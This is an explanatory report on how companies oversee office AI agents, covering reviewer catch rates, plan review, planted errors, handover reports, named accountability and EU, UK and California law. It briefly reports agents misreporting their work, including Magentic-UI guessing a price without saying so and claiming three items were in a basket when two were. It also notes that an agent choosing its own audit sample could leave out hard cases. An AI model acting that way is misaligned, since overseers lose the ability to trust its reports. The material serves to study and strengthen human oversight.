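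It is also hard to decide which actions count as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing the roles of three reviewers. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. A help desk can settle most refunds by checking its policy, but two sensible managers might well disagree about whether a contractor should see the sales forecast.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The simulation can't provide that number because its capacities are assumptions.

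### When agents produce more than people can review

Some agents work too fast for even an alert person to read what they do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

A full review of the invented help desk's tickets takes most of a working day, so the company would need almost one full-time reviewer for each agent. It can start a second copy of the agent in minutes, but hiring and training a reviewer takes months.

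Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a case with far higher volumes. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. That is at least 50 messages a minute, and reading them all at five seconds each would have taken 25 hours. The story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, and the retailer isn't named, so the case illustrates the problem but isn't strong evidence of how often it happens. A cap on the number of messages would have limited the damage without anyone having to read them all.

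Removing approval requests can also move the work of reviewing to a later stage. Anthropic reports that business-plan customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The company doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase, since those users may have been more productive anyway. But if people still review each finished change, they have about 25% more to read. At Nuro, the self-driving company, agents work overnight, and by morning they have left finished changes for engineers to review.

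### Two hundred actions, two of them harmful

To compare a broad review with a narrow one, suppose the invented help desk's agent proposes 200 actions in a night, two of which are harmful and could be anywhere in the list. At the testers' rates, the supervisor catches 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 she reviews and 5% of those after that.

If she reviews all 200, her average catch rate is 8% (17% for a quarter of the actions and 5% for the rest), so she stops 0.16 harmful actions a night, or about one a week. If an automated check instead flags 20 actions for her to review, including 80% of the harmful ones, she sees 1.6 harmful actions a night on average and stops 17% of them, or 0.27 a night.

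| | Review all 200 | Review 20 flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the supervisor sees | 2 | 1.6 |
| Harmful actions she stops | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Harmful actions that go through | 1.84 | 1.73 |
| Time at two minutes each | 6 hours 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Cost of checking per harmful action stopped | $1,250 | $74 |

Under the rule for when a check pays for itself, reviewing everything is worthwhile only if a harmful action costs more than $1,250 on average. The narrow review is worthwhile once that average reaches about $74.

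If the flagged actions included less than 47% of the harmful ones, the supervisor would stop more harm by reviewing all 200 actions. The full review would also stop more if her catch rate after the first 50 stayed above about 12.5%. In either case, it would take her six more hours a day. Reviewing 20 actions picked at random would be far worse than either approach, because she would usually see no harmful actions.

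Both reviews let most of the harmful actions through. The company would gain more by designing reviews that give the supervisor the evidence she needs to judge the 20 flagged actions than by adding to the list. If she caught 41% of the harmful ones, as the managers did with errors in documents, she would stop 0.66 a night instead of 0.27. But even a perfect reviewer would not see the 0.4 harmful actions that the check failed to flag, so the permissions, caps and means of undoing the agent's work have to cover those.

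The 17% and 5% come from a test in which people judged coding commands, and nobody has measured the equivalent rates for refunds or access requests. The help desk's rate could be several times higher, or lower if wrong refunds are harder to spot than dangerous commands. It can measure this by adding fake harmful requests, which do nothing if approved, to the supervisor's queue and counting how many she stops. Until then, it should assume that most harmful actions will be approved when it sets its caps and recovery plans.

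## Designing reviews that people can carry out

At the catch rates measured so far, a supervisor who reviews 20 flagged actions still approves most of the harmful ones. A company can try to raise that rate by changing what she sees, when she sees it and how much else she has to do. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 proposed remedies. Some make reviewers think before approving, and some limit which decisions reach them. Others measure or train the reviewers, reduce their workload, or remove reasons to approve carelessly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, but researchers have tested few of them with agents.

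| Practice | What it should prevent | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the agent's plan | One misunderstanding repeated in many cases | Tested, with mixed results |
| Agreeing limits in advance | Too many approval requests | In use; effect on reviewers untested |
| Attaching evidence to an escalation | Judging a case by the agent's account of it | Proposed |
| Offering a choice of actions | Approving by reflex | Proposed |
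| Judging a case before seeing the agent's answer | Adopting the agent's answer | Tested with AI advice, not with agents' actions |
| Grouped review | Missing a pattern across cases | In use; effect untested |
| Random samples of closed cases | Errors that nobody flagged | In use; effect untested |
| Planted errors | Inattention that nobody notices | Used to measure reviewers, not tested as a remedy |
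| Comparing the agent's summary with the log | Relying on a false report | Proposed |
| Work without the agent, rotation, protected time, suitable targets | Loss of skill and attention | Proposed |

### Before the run

An agent can list the steps it intends to take and wait for a person to accept or change the plan. Suppose a billing fault has charged 30 customers of the example help desk twice. The agent proposes to find every customer with two payments for the same month, refund the second payment and send an apology. The supervisor reviews the plan in ten minutes, while approving 30 separate refunds would take an hour. She notices that the plan has no step for checking whether a colleague has already refunded the customer by phone. She could easily have missed this in a single refund request, which shows only a name and an amount.

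According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may well read plans more closely, because a plan arrives before the work starts and concerns what the user wants, while permission requests keep arriving during the work.

But people who read both with equal care could produce the same gap. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands contain something the user would do differently, a user who reads everything will reject those shares. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, since the agent has not yet done any work, and they may ask for plans mainly when a task is complicated. To show that people read plans more closely, researchers would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and in single commands, then compare how many faults people catch in each.

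*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people do with faulty plans. In the study, 248 people completed six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, with an agent in a simulated environment. About half the participants could edit the agent's plans. In one of the three faulty plans, a single step combined two actions, so the agent missed a transaction. Nobody completed this task correctly with the original plan, but 10% to 13% did when they could edit it.

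Editing also spoiled some good plans. In one task with a sound plan, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it. Across all six tasks, editing made no clear difference to success, and participants found it more demanding. For each faulty plan, no more than 27% of any group correctly judged whether to trust it, compared with at least 75% for the sound plans.

These results suggest that a help desk should choose a few plans that each cover many tickets and have someone who knows the policy review them. Asking staff to edit every plan could do more harm than good.

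An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so the company should turn the plan into limits that software enforces. For the double charges, the payment system could allow at most 30 refunds that night, each equal to the second payment and sent to the card that made it. The supervisor then doesn't have to approve them one by one. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also blocked some actions in advance. Somebody has to take the time to write and update the limits, and limits that are too tight produce extra requests.

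### During the run

Some cases will still need a person's decision, and while a few go to somebody on call, the rest wait until morning. If the agent only reports that a customer was charged twice and recommends a $600 refund, the reviewer has to search for the evidence or trust the agent. A better escalation includes the two payment records, any earlier refunds, the relevant policy paragraph, and a list of what the agent looked for and didn't find. Software should copy the records directly from the payment system, because the agent could make a mistake retyping them.

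The list of missing information matters because agents sometimes fill gaps with guesses. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent several tasks at once and checked the results. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of them noticed. Nine of the 12 complained that the agent's record of its work was too long, repetitive or hard to follow.

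Four participants also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of just accepting or rejecting its proposal. A help desk could offer the reviewer a choice of actions. If a manager asks to open a former colleague's mailbox, the reviewer could choose between granting full access, forwarding new messages for 30 days, having IT search for one named document, and refusing. To choose sensibly, the reviewer has to think about what the manager needs, whereas an "approve" button makes it possible to agree by reflex. The list should also include "none of these", because the agent may have left out the best option, and the software shouldn't preselect an answer.

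An experiment by He and colleagues offers indirect support for letting people correct an agent's actions. In a travel task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the instructions. When the agent carried out the plan alone, 3% to 6% of participants got the right result. When participants could comment on or replace each action, 22% to 23% did, though most still got the wrong result. The experiment compared this involvement only with no involvement, so it doesn't show that correcting an action works better than approving or refusing it.

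### Judging the case before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may use it as the starting point for her own. To prevent this, the company can have her record her decision before she sees the agent's. For a large refund, she would look at the order, the payments and the policy, and enter an amount. If it matches the agent's, the payment goes ahead, and if it doesn't, she has a specific reason to look again. The company also gets a record of how often she and the agent disagree.

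Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for its suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. In two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation.

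| When the AI was wrong, participants … | Ordinary designs | Designs that force thought | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| followed its wrong choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| found the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The designs that forced people to think helped, but participants with no AI did much better on these questions than either group. The three designs' results didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

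Forcing people to think also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 56% with the ordinary ones. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people did roughly five percentage points worse with them when the AI was right. If an agent gets only 3% of refunds wrong, its reviewers have far more chances to reject a correct answer than to catch a wrong one. A company should reserve this practice for decisions where a missed error does much more harm than a needless second look.

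Participants rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex. On average they liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance. But people who did better when the suggestions were wrong tended to give lower ratings for liking and trust, so a company that lets its staff choose their favorite review screen may end up with one that catches fewer errors. The benefit of the designs that forced people to think was larger for those who enjoy demanding mental work.

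A newer experiment used tasks closer to the work of office agents. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the five plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. Another had to imagine what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

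Participants who had to think about assumptions judged the work most accurately. They were significantly more accurate than those who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly more accurate than those who answered neither question. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" question as more helpful.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, ranks the four groups in the reverse order. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent, so they may have reversed a label in the analysis. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence on either question.

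It is also unclear when to interrupt people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of programming practice, suggests interrupting programmers who are working fast when they are about to accept a change, but acknowledges that this rule is untested for changes made by autonomous agents. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that such interruptions can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A help desk might limit interruptions to two or three decisions a day, since reviewers would probably learn to click through 50.

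### After the run

Staff can check most overnight work only once the agent has finished, so how the company presents that work matters a lot. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three designs by showing 12 people answers that an agent had already produced and asking whether each was correct.

| Design | What the reviewer sees first | Wrong answers caught | Average time on a wrong answer |
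|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | A diagram of the agent's main steps | 39% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | A checklist of what a correct answer requires, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 9 min 2 s |

Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But the participants' reasons suggest why the flowchart did worst. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without the details that contain the error.

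For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full record and tested this display on 12 new people. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they accepted two more correct answers with the new one.

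Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 3 minutes 50 seconds on average compared with 4 minutes 31 seconds without it. But participants who missed an error were more confident in their judgement when they used the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

Green ticks next to the requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. At a help desk, the ticks should come from the systems concerned, such as a check in the payment system that a customer has had no earlier refund. The groups were small and the participants all worked for a large technology company, so other offices might see different effects.

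Grouped review puts related actions side by side, which would have made the four payroll unlocks in the earlier example easier to spot. Some companies already review agents' work in finished units. At Adobe, according to Anthropic, agents build and check pricing pages, and engineers review the finished changes. A supervisor may approve a whole group as carelessly as she would a single request, so the software should put the unusual actions in each group first.

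Random samples can reveal errors that neither the agent nor the automated check has flagged. If the supervisor examines five closed tickets a night for a month and finds no errors in the 150, the agent's error rate is probably below 2%, provided that she would have recognised any error. The ticket system should pick the tickets, because an agent that chose its own sample could leave out the difficult ones. At two minutes per ticket, the review takes ten minutes a night. The sample is too small to catch most errors before they do harm, so it is mainly useful for showing when the agent is getting worse.

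Planted errors, such as the fake requests described earlier, test the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes time because a reliable estimate requires many planted errors. If the supervisor catches 8 out of 20, her true catch rate could be between about 19% and 64%. Catching 40 out of 100 would narrow that range to between about 30% and 50%.

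Telling a reviewer afterwards which planted errors she missed may also help, as it seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. But each planted error takes up review time, and the company must make sure none can reach a customer. The company can test the agent in a similar way, for example by asking it to summarise a file that staff have deleted and checking whether it admits that it can't.

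The agent's summary needs checking too. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a participant had Magentic-UI order a pizza and some side dishes. The agent recorded that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Comparing the summary with the agent's own record would not have revealed the error. A company should therefore compare the summary with the logs of the systems the agent changed. Ordinary software can do this for amounts, recipients and permissions, and show the supervisor only the differences.

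### A handover report and half an hour to read it

Suppose the invented company now lets its agent reset ordinary passwords, grant standard access and pay refunds below $67 without approval. At night, an administrator on call approves resets of other administrators' passwords. Software fills in the handover report from the company's systems, except for one entry that the agent writes.

| Handover report (invented) | Tuesday 6 p.m. to Wednesday 8 a.m. |
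|---|---|
| Result | 200 tickets: the agent closed 143 alone and 2 after approval; 55 are waiting for staff. The run finished normally. |
| Urgent | Between 01:05 and 01:25 the agent unlocked four payroll accounts. Nobody has confirmed by phone that their owners asked for this. |
| Urgent | A manager wants to open the mailbox of a colleague who left last week. Four options attached. |
| Actions without approval | 88 password resets and unlocks (usually 80 to 95), 30 grants of standard access (usually 25 to 35), 25 refunds totalling $750 (cap: $1,500) |
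| Still possible to stop | 25 emails to refund customers, on hold until 9 a.m. |
| Summary and log disagree | Ticket 118: the agent's note mentions access to the sales folder. The log shows access to the sales and finance folders. |
| Missing information and assumptions (written by the agent) | Two refund tickets had no order number. The agent matched them by email address and amount. |
| Blocked actions | Three attempts to grant access beyond the standard set. All three tickets are waiting for staff. |
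| Random sample | Five closed tickets chosen by the ticket system, with links to the original records |
| Waiting | 30 access requests, 17 refunds, 8 unusual cases |

The supervisor could spend the first half-hour of her day as follows.

| Minutes | What she does |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Checks whether the run finished and compares the totals with the usual range and the cap |
| 3–10 | Calls the security team about the payroll accounts and decides who should handle the mailbox request |
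| 10–14 | Withdraws the access to the finance folder, asks why the agent granted it, and checks the two refunds without order numbers |
| 14–24 | Judges the five sampled tickets from the original records, and only then reads the agent's notes |
| 24–28 | Assigns the 55 waiting tickets to named colleagues |
| 28–30 | Records any errors and decides whether to release the emails |

If one of the sampled tickets is wrong, she should keep the emails on hold and look for similar cases, even if that takes longer than half an hour. The plan also doesn't cover deciding the waiting tickets, which takes 110 minutes at two minutes each, or about 37 minutes for each of three colleagues.

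This proposed layout combines several of the practices above. A company can test it by planting an error in the night's work and seeing whether the supervisor finds it, first with the old report and then with the new one.

### Over months

To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues propose that staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. Deciding ten ordinary refunds a week by hand would take each of the help desk's five staff 20 minutes. New staff would learn what an ordinary case looks like, and the company could compare these manual decisions with the agent's.

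Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, and rotating people between tasks or between working with and without AI. These measures don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. However, someone who reviews refunds only every third week may miss a slow change in the agent's work. Written notes on recent errors can reduce that risk.

The half-hour morning review has to be free of phone calls and other tickets, or the supervisor will skip the sample, which is the slowest part. The reviews take two and a half hours in a five-day week. The company should include that time in the cost of running the agent, because otherwise it may disappear in the first busy week.

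Performance targets can undermine even a well-designed review. If the supervisor's bonus depends on how many tickets the team closes by 9 a.m., each careful check costs her money. Mitchell and colleagues advise removing such targets and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. Rewarding refusals would be no better, because it would encourage her to refuse harmless requests. Rewarding her for the share of planted errors she catches is more sensible, but she might learn to recognise planted errors instead of real ones.

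Measuring how well people review also requires watching them work. Mitchell and colleagues' inventory includes tracking whether reviewers spend less time per case, disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Timing data can also mislead, because a reviewer who knows the company records her time can leave a ticket open for two minutes without reading it. Dissanayake and colleagues couldn't reliably detect missed faults even with eye tracking and heart-rate data, so there is little reason to collect such intrusive data.

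Planted errors measure the catch rate more directly and require less data about each person. The company should tell staff that it uses them, show each reviewer's results only to that reviewer, and give managers the team's average. A manager then can't see which reviewer needs help unless that person asks for it, but staff have less reason to treat the test as a threat to their jobs.

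## Who answers for the agent's work, and what the law requires

The morning review, the spending cap and the stop button each need a person responsible for them. If a company assigns a duty only to "the IT team", no particular person has to answer the phone at 3 a.m., so it should write down one name and one deputy for each of the duties below.

### Four duties that need a name

| Duty (invented help desk) | Authority | Knowledge | Time |
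|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the agent's purpose and permissions: the head of support | Can grant, refuse or withdraw any permission | What each kind of error costs, and how many checked cases support each permission | Half a day a month |
| Reviewing the work: the supervisor | Can refuse or reverse any action, including one that a senior manager requested | How to decide the cases without the agent | Half an hour each morning, plus the waiting approvals |
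| Stopping the agent: the administrator on call | Can stop it at once without asking | How the stop control works, and what to do with half-finished tickets | On call for the whole 14-hour run |
| Answering people affected: a customer service manager | Can correct a record, pay compensation and apologise | What happened in the case, according to the systems' own logs | Enough to reply within two working days |

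Stopping the agent for an hour delays about 14 tickets, while an agent that has misread the refund policy can keep paying refunds until it reaches its cap. The administrator should therefore be free to stop the agent on suspicion, without blame for a false alarm.

In a small company, one person may have several of these duties. But the person who widens the agent's permissions should not be the only one who checks its results, particularly if their own targets depend on the savings.

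The reviewer's pay shouldn't depend on how many tickets she closes, for the same reason her bonus shouldn't. If she earned 50 cents per closed ticket, spending ten minutes on a $600 refund instead of two would cost her $2, because she could have closed four other tickets in the extra eight minutes. Hasty approvals may also be weak evidence if the company later has to show that a person really made the decision.

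The company remains responsible for the agent's work even when it names a reviewer. If the reviewer has one hour for 110 approvals, whoever set that workload shares the blame for what she misses. Some managers assign themselves less of the responsibility when the agent is called an employee.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

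*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

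Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to believe.

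He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages. The damages appear to be $20 too low. The two tickets cost $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the ruling, and there is another $10 error in the price of the reduced fares.

The ruling is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Rivers decided on written submissions from a passenger without a lawyer and an airline employee. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the case doesn't show whether such terms could protect a company. Air Canada also gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Another company might argue that it took reasonable care by testing its agent on hundreds of similar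 questions, but the ruling offers little guidance on how much testing is enough.

The chatbot also gave only information, while an office agent can pay money or close an account. Still, the reasoning would apply to a help desk agent that emails a customer the wrong refund deadline. Moffatt had a screenshot, but the company should keep its own copy of everything the agent tells customers. Otherwise, it would have to take the customer's word for what the agent wrote.

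### Which office tasks carry specific duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a company's duties depend mainly on what it uses a system for. The strictest duties relevant to an office apply to "high-risk" uses. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists these uses, which in employment include recruiting, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. The list also includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud.

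| Task for an office agent | Probable status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sorting tickets by type and urgency | Not high-risk |
| Paying or refusing an ordinary refund | Not high-risk |
| Passing each ticket to the next free employee | Not high-risk |
| Giving the most valuable tickets to the fastest employees | High-risk |
| Arranging times for job interviews | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
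| Ranking job applicants | High-risk |
| Recommending whom to dismiss | High-risk |
| Assessing whether a customer can repay a loan | High-risk |

The two ways of distributing tickets look much alike in software. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, describes a law firm's system that allocates work using lawyers' turnaround times and how quickly they answer emails. The Commission counts this as high-risk because it affects people's working conditions and careers. A help desk's agent could end up in the same category by accident if somebody added each employee's average closing time to its routing rules. The agent's owner should therefore review any new purpose for the agent as carefully as a new permission.

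Such a change could also make the company the system's "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system or markets it under their own name. The company would then have the provider's design duties as well as the duties of a "deployer", an organisation that uses the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original supplier to help the new provider, unless the supplier clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

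Adding a human approver doesn't take a use off the list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), as reported in the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, treat human involvement only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, such as preparing work or tidying up what a person has finished. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

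The list could also cover software that checks the reviewers. A company that used an AI system to score how carefully its supervisor reads tickets would be evaluating a worker's performance. Using a simple script to count the planted errors she catches carries less legal risk, because the script probably isn't an AI system.

Consumer and data protection rules still apply to routine ticket work. If an AI system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Every company that uses AI at work must also take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", but since the July amendment it no longer has to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

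### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An office agent whose supplier replaces its model every few months could soon lose this exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change.

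According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must make it possible for the people who oversee the system to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse a result, and stop the system in a safe state. The stop control described earlier, with its list of half-finished tickets, would suit the requirement for a safe stop.

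Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and that rule has exceptions.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough. They argue that the bias also depends on how a system looks and where people use it, and that a duty on providers only partly covers these factors. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports their doubt, because participants missed most of the silent faults despite a warning that the tests were limited.

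The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A company would probably fail this test if it gave the job to a junior employee who can't refuse a director, and it might also fail if it gave her only 33 seconds per case.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also tell people when such a system makes or supports decisions about them.

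But neither article specifies what share of the agent's errors a reviewer must catch, or requires a company to measure the share she does catch. A company could train its reviewer, give her authority and keep every log, and still not know whether she notices wrong results.

### When a human decision doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a job or a loan would normally qualify, but refusing a $30 refund normally wouldn't. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

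An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign whatever the agent recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the lender makes the formal decision but can't explain the score.

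The court didn't say how much human review would be enough, but guidance from European data protection authorities requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to Article 22, so companies should check the wording in force before they rely on it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, a company must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act leaves ministers to define "meaningful" more closely. It also permits more automated decisions than before, as long as people can learn about the decision, object,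 contest it and get a human to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted.

These tests are awkward for a company with a good agent, because a manager's approval rate will be high whether she reviews the agent's work carefully or signs without reading. To show that the manager really decides, the company needs other evidence, such as the records she opened, the reasons she wrote before seeing the recommendation, and the planted errors she caught.

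### California's dismissal law and Singapore's framework

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, which is broader than the law.

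An employer that meets further conditions may still rely "primarily" on such a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). A person must corroborate the result using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer can't use a result that the evidence doesn't support. The worker must receive a written notice that names a contact, and they can ask for a description of their data that the system used.

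Suppose the software at the hypothetical help desk recommends dismissing an employee because he closes 30% fewer tickets than last year. A manager who only confirms the count won't learn why it fell. If she opens the tickets, she may find that the agent now handles the password resets, leaving him with the disputed charges and mailbox requests, which take far longer. The requirement to look at the underlying information is useful because it could lead her to this explanation.

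In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill than this law, one that also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments. According to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025), he objected that it would have required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Other state rules already prohibit discrimination through automated systems, and privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

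Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before launch, divide responsibility clearly among the people involved, apply technical controls, and inform and train users. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible or high-stakes actions, rather than at every step. It also recommends regular audits of whether the oversight works. A company could carry out these audits by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

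### The dispute over mandatory human approval

One reason to require a human decision is that a score can leave out relevant facts, like the harder tickets in the dismissal example. Another is fairness to the worker, who can then explain his side to a manager with the power to change the decision. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) presents human oversight as a way to prevent abuses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, warned that leaving life-changing decisions to automated systems without human oversight can be hazardous.

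In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, public policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the protection these policies assume. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and then blame the person overseeing it. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

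According to the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, Green proposes that institutions should first have to justify using a system, and that the public should then have a democratic say in whether they may use it. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. Anthropic also starts from the weakness of human approval, but it would replace most approval requests with an automated check.

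The two debates concern different amounts of work. Anthropic's testers faced dozens of commands in a session. A company that dismisses ten people a year can spend three hours on each case, or 30 hours a year. Spending three hours on each of the help desk's 60 nightly access requests would take 180 hours a night. Anthropic's results are therefore a good argument against approving every office action, but a poor one against requiring a person to decide on dismissals. Still, time alone isn't enough, since the managers Wiles and colleagues tested missed most of the errors even when they gave the documents their full attention.

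None of these parties has fully explained what would prove that oversight works, but their arguments suggest what each might accept. Supporters of SB 947 would probably look at whether the reviewer used independent evidence, had the power to refuse, and sometimes did refuse. Before a policy is adopted, Green would want evidence that people can perform the kind of oversight it relies on. Anthropic's own test suggests that the company would compare how many harmful actions people stop with how many an automated check stops.

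One experiment could supply much of this evidence. A supplier or regulator could write fictitious dismissal files in which the facts don't support the charge, then give managers half of the files with an agent's recommendation to dismiss and half without one. If managers rejected 80% of the unfounded dismissals on their own but only 60% after seeing the recommendation, the recommendation would be making their decisions worse. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 80 files in each group, more than most companies could manage alone. The files should also include some well-founded dismissals, to identify managers who reject every dismissal.

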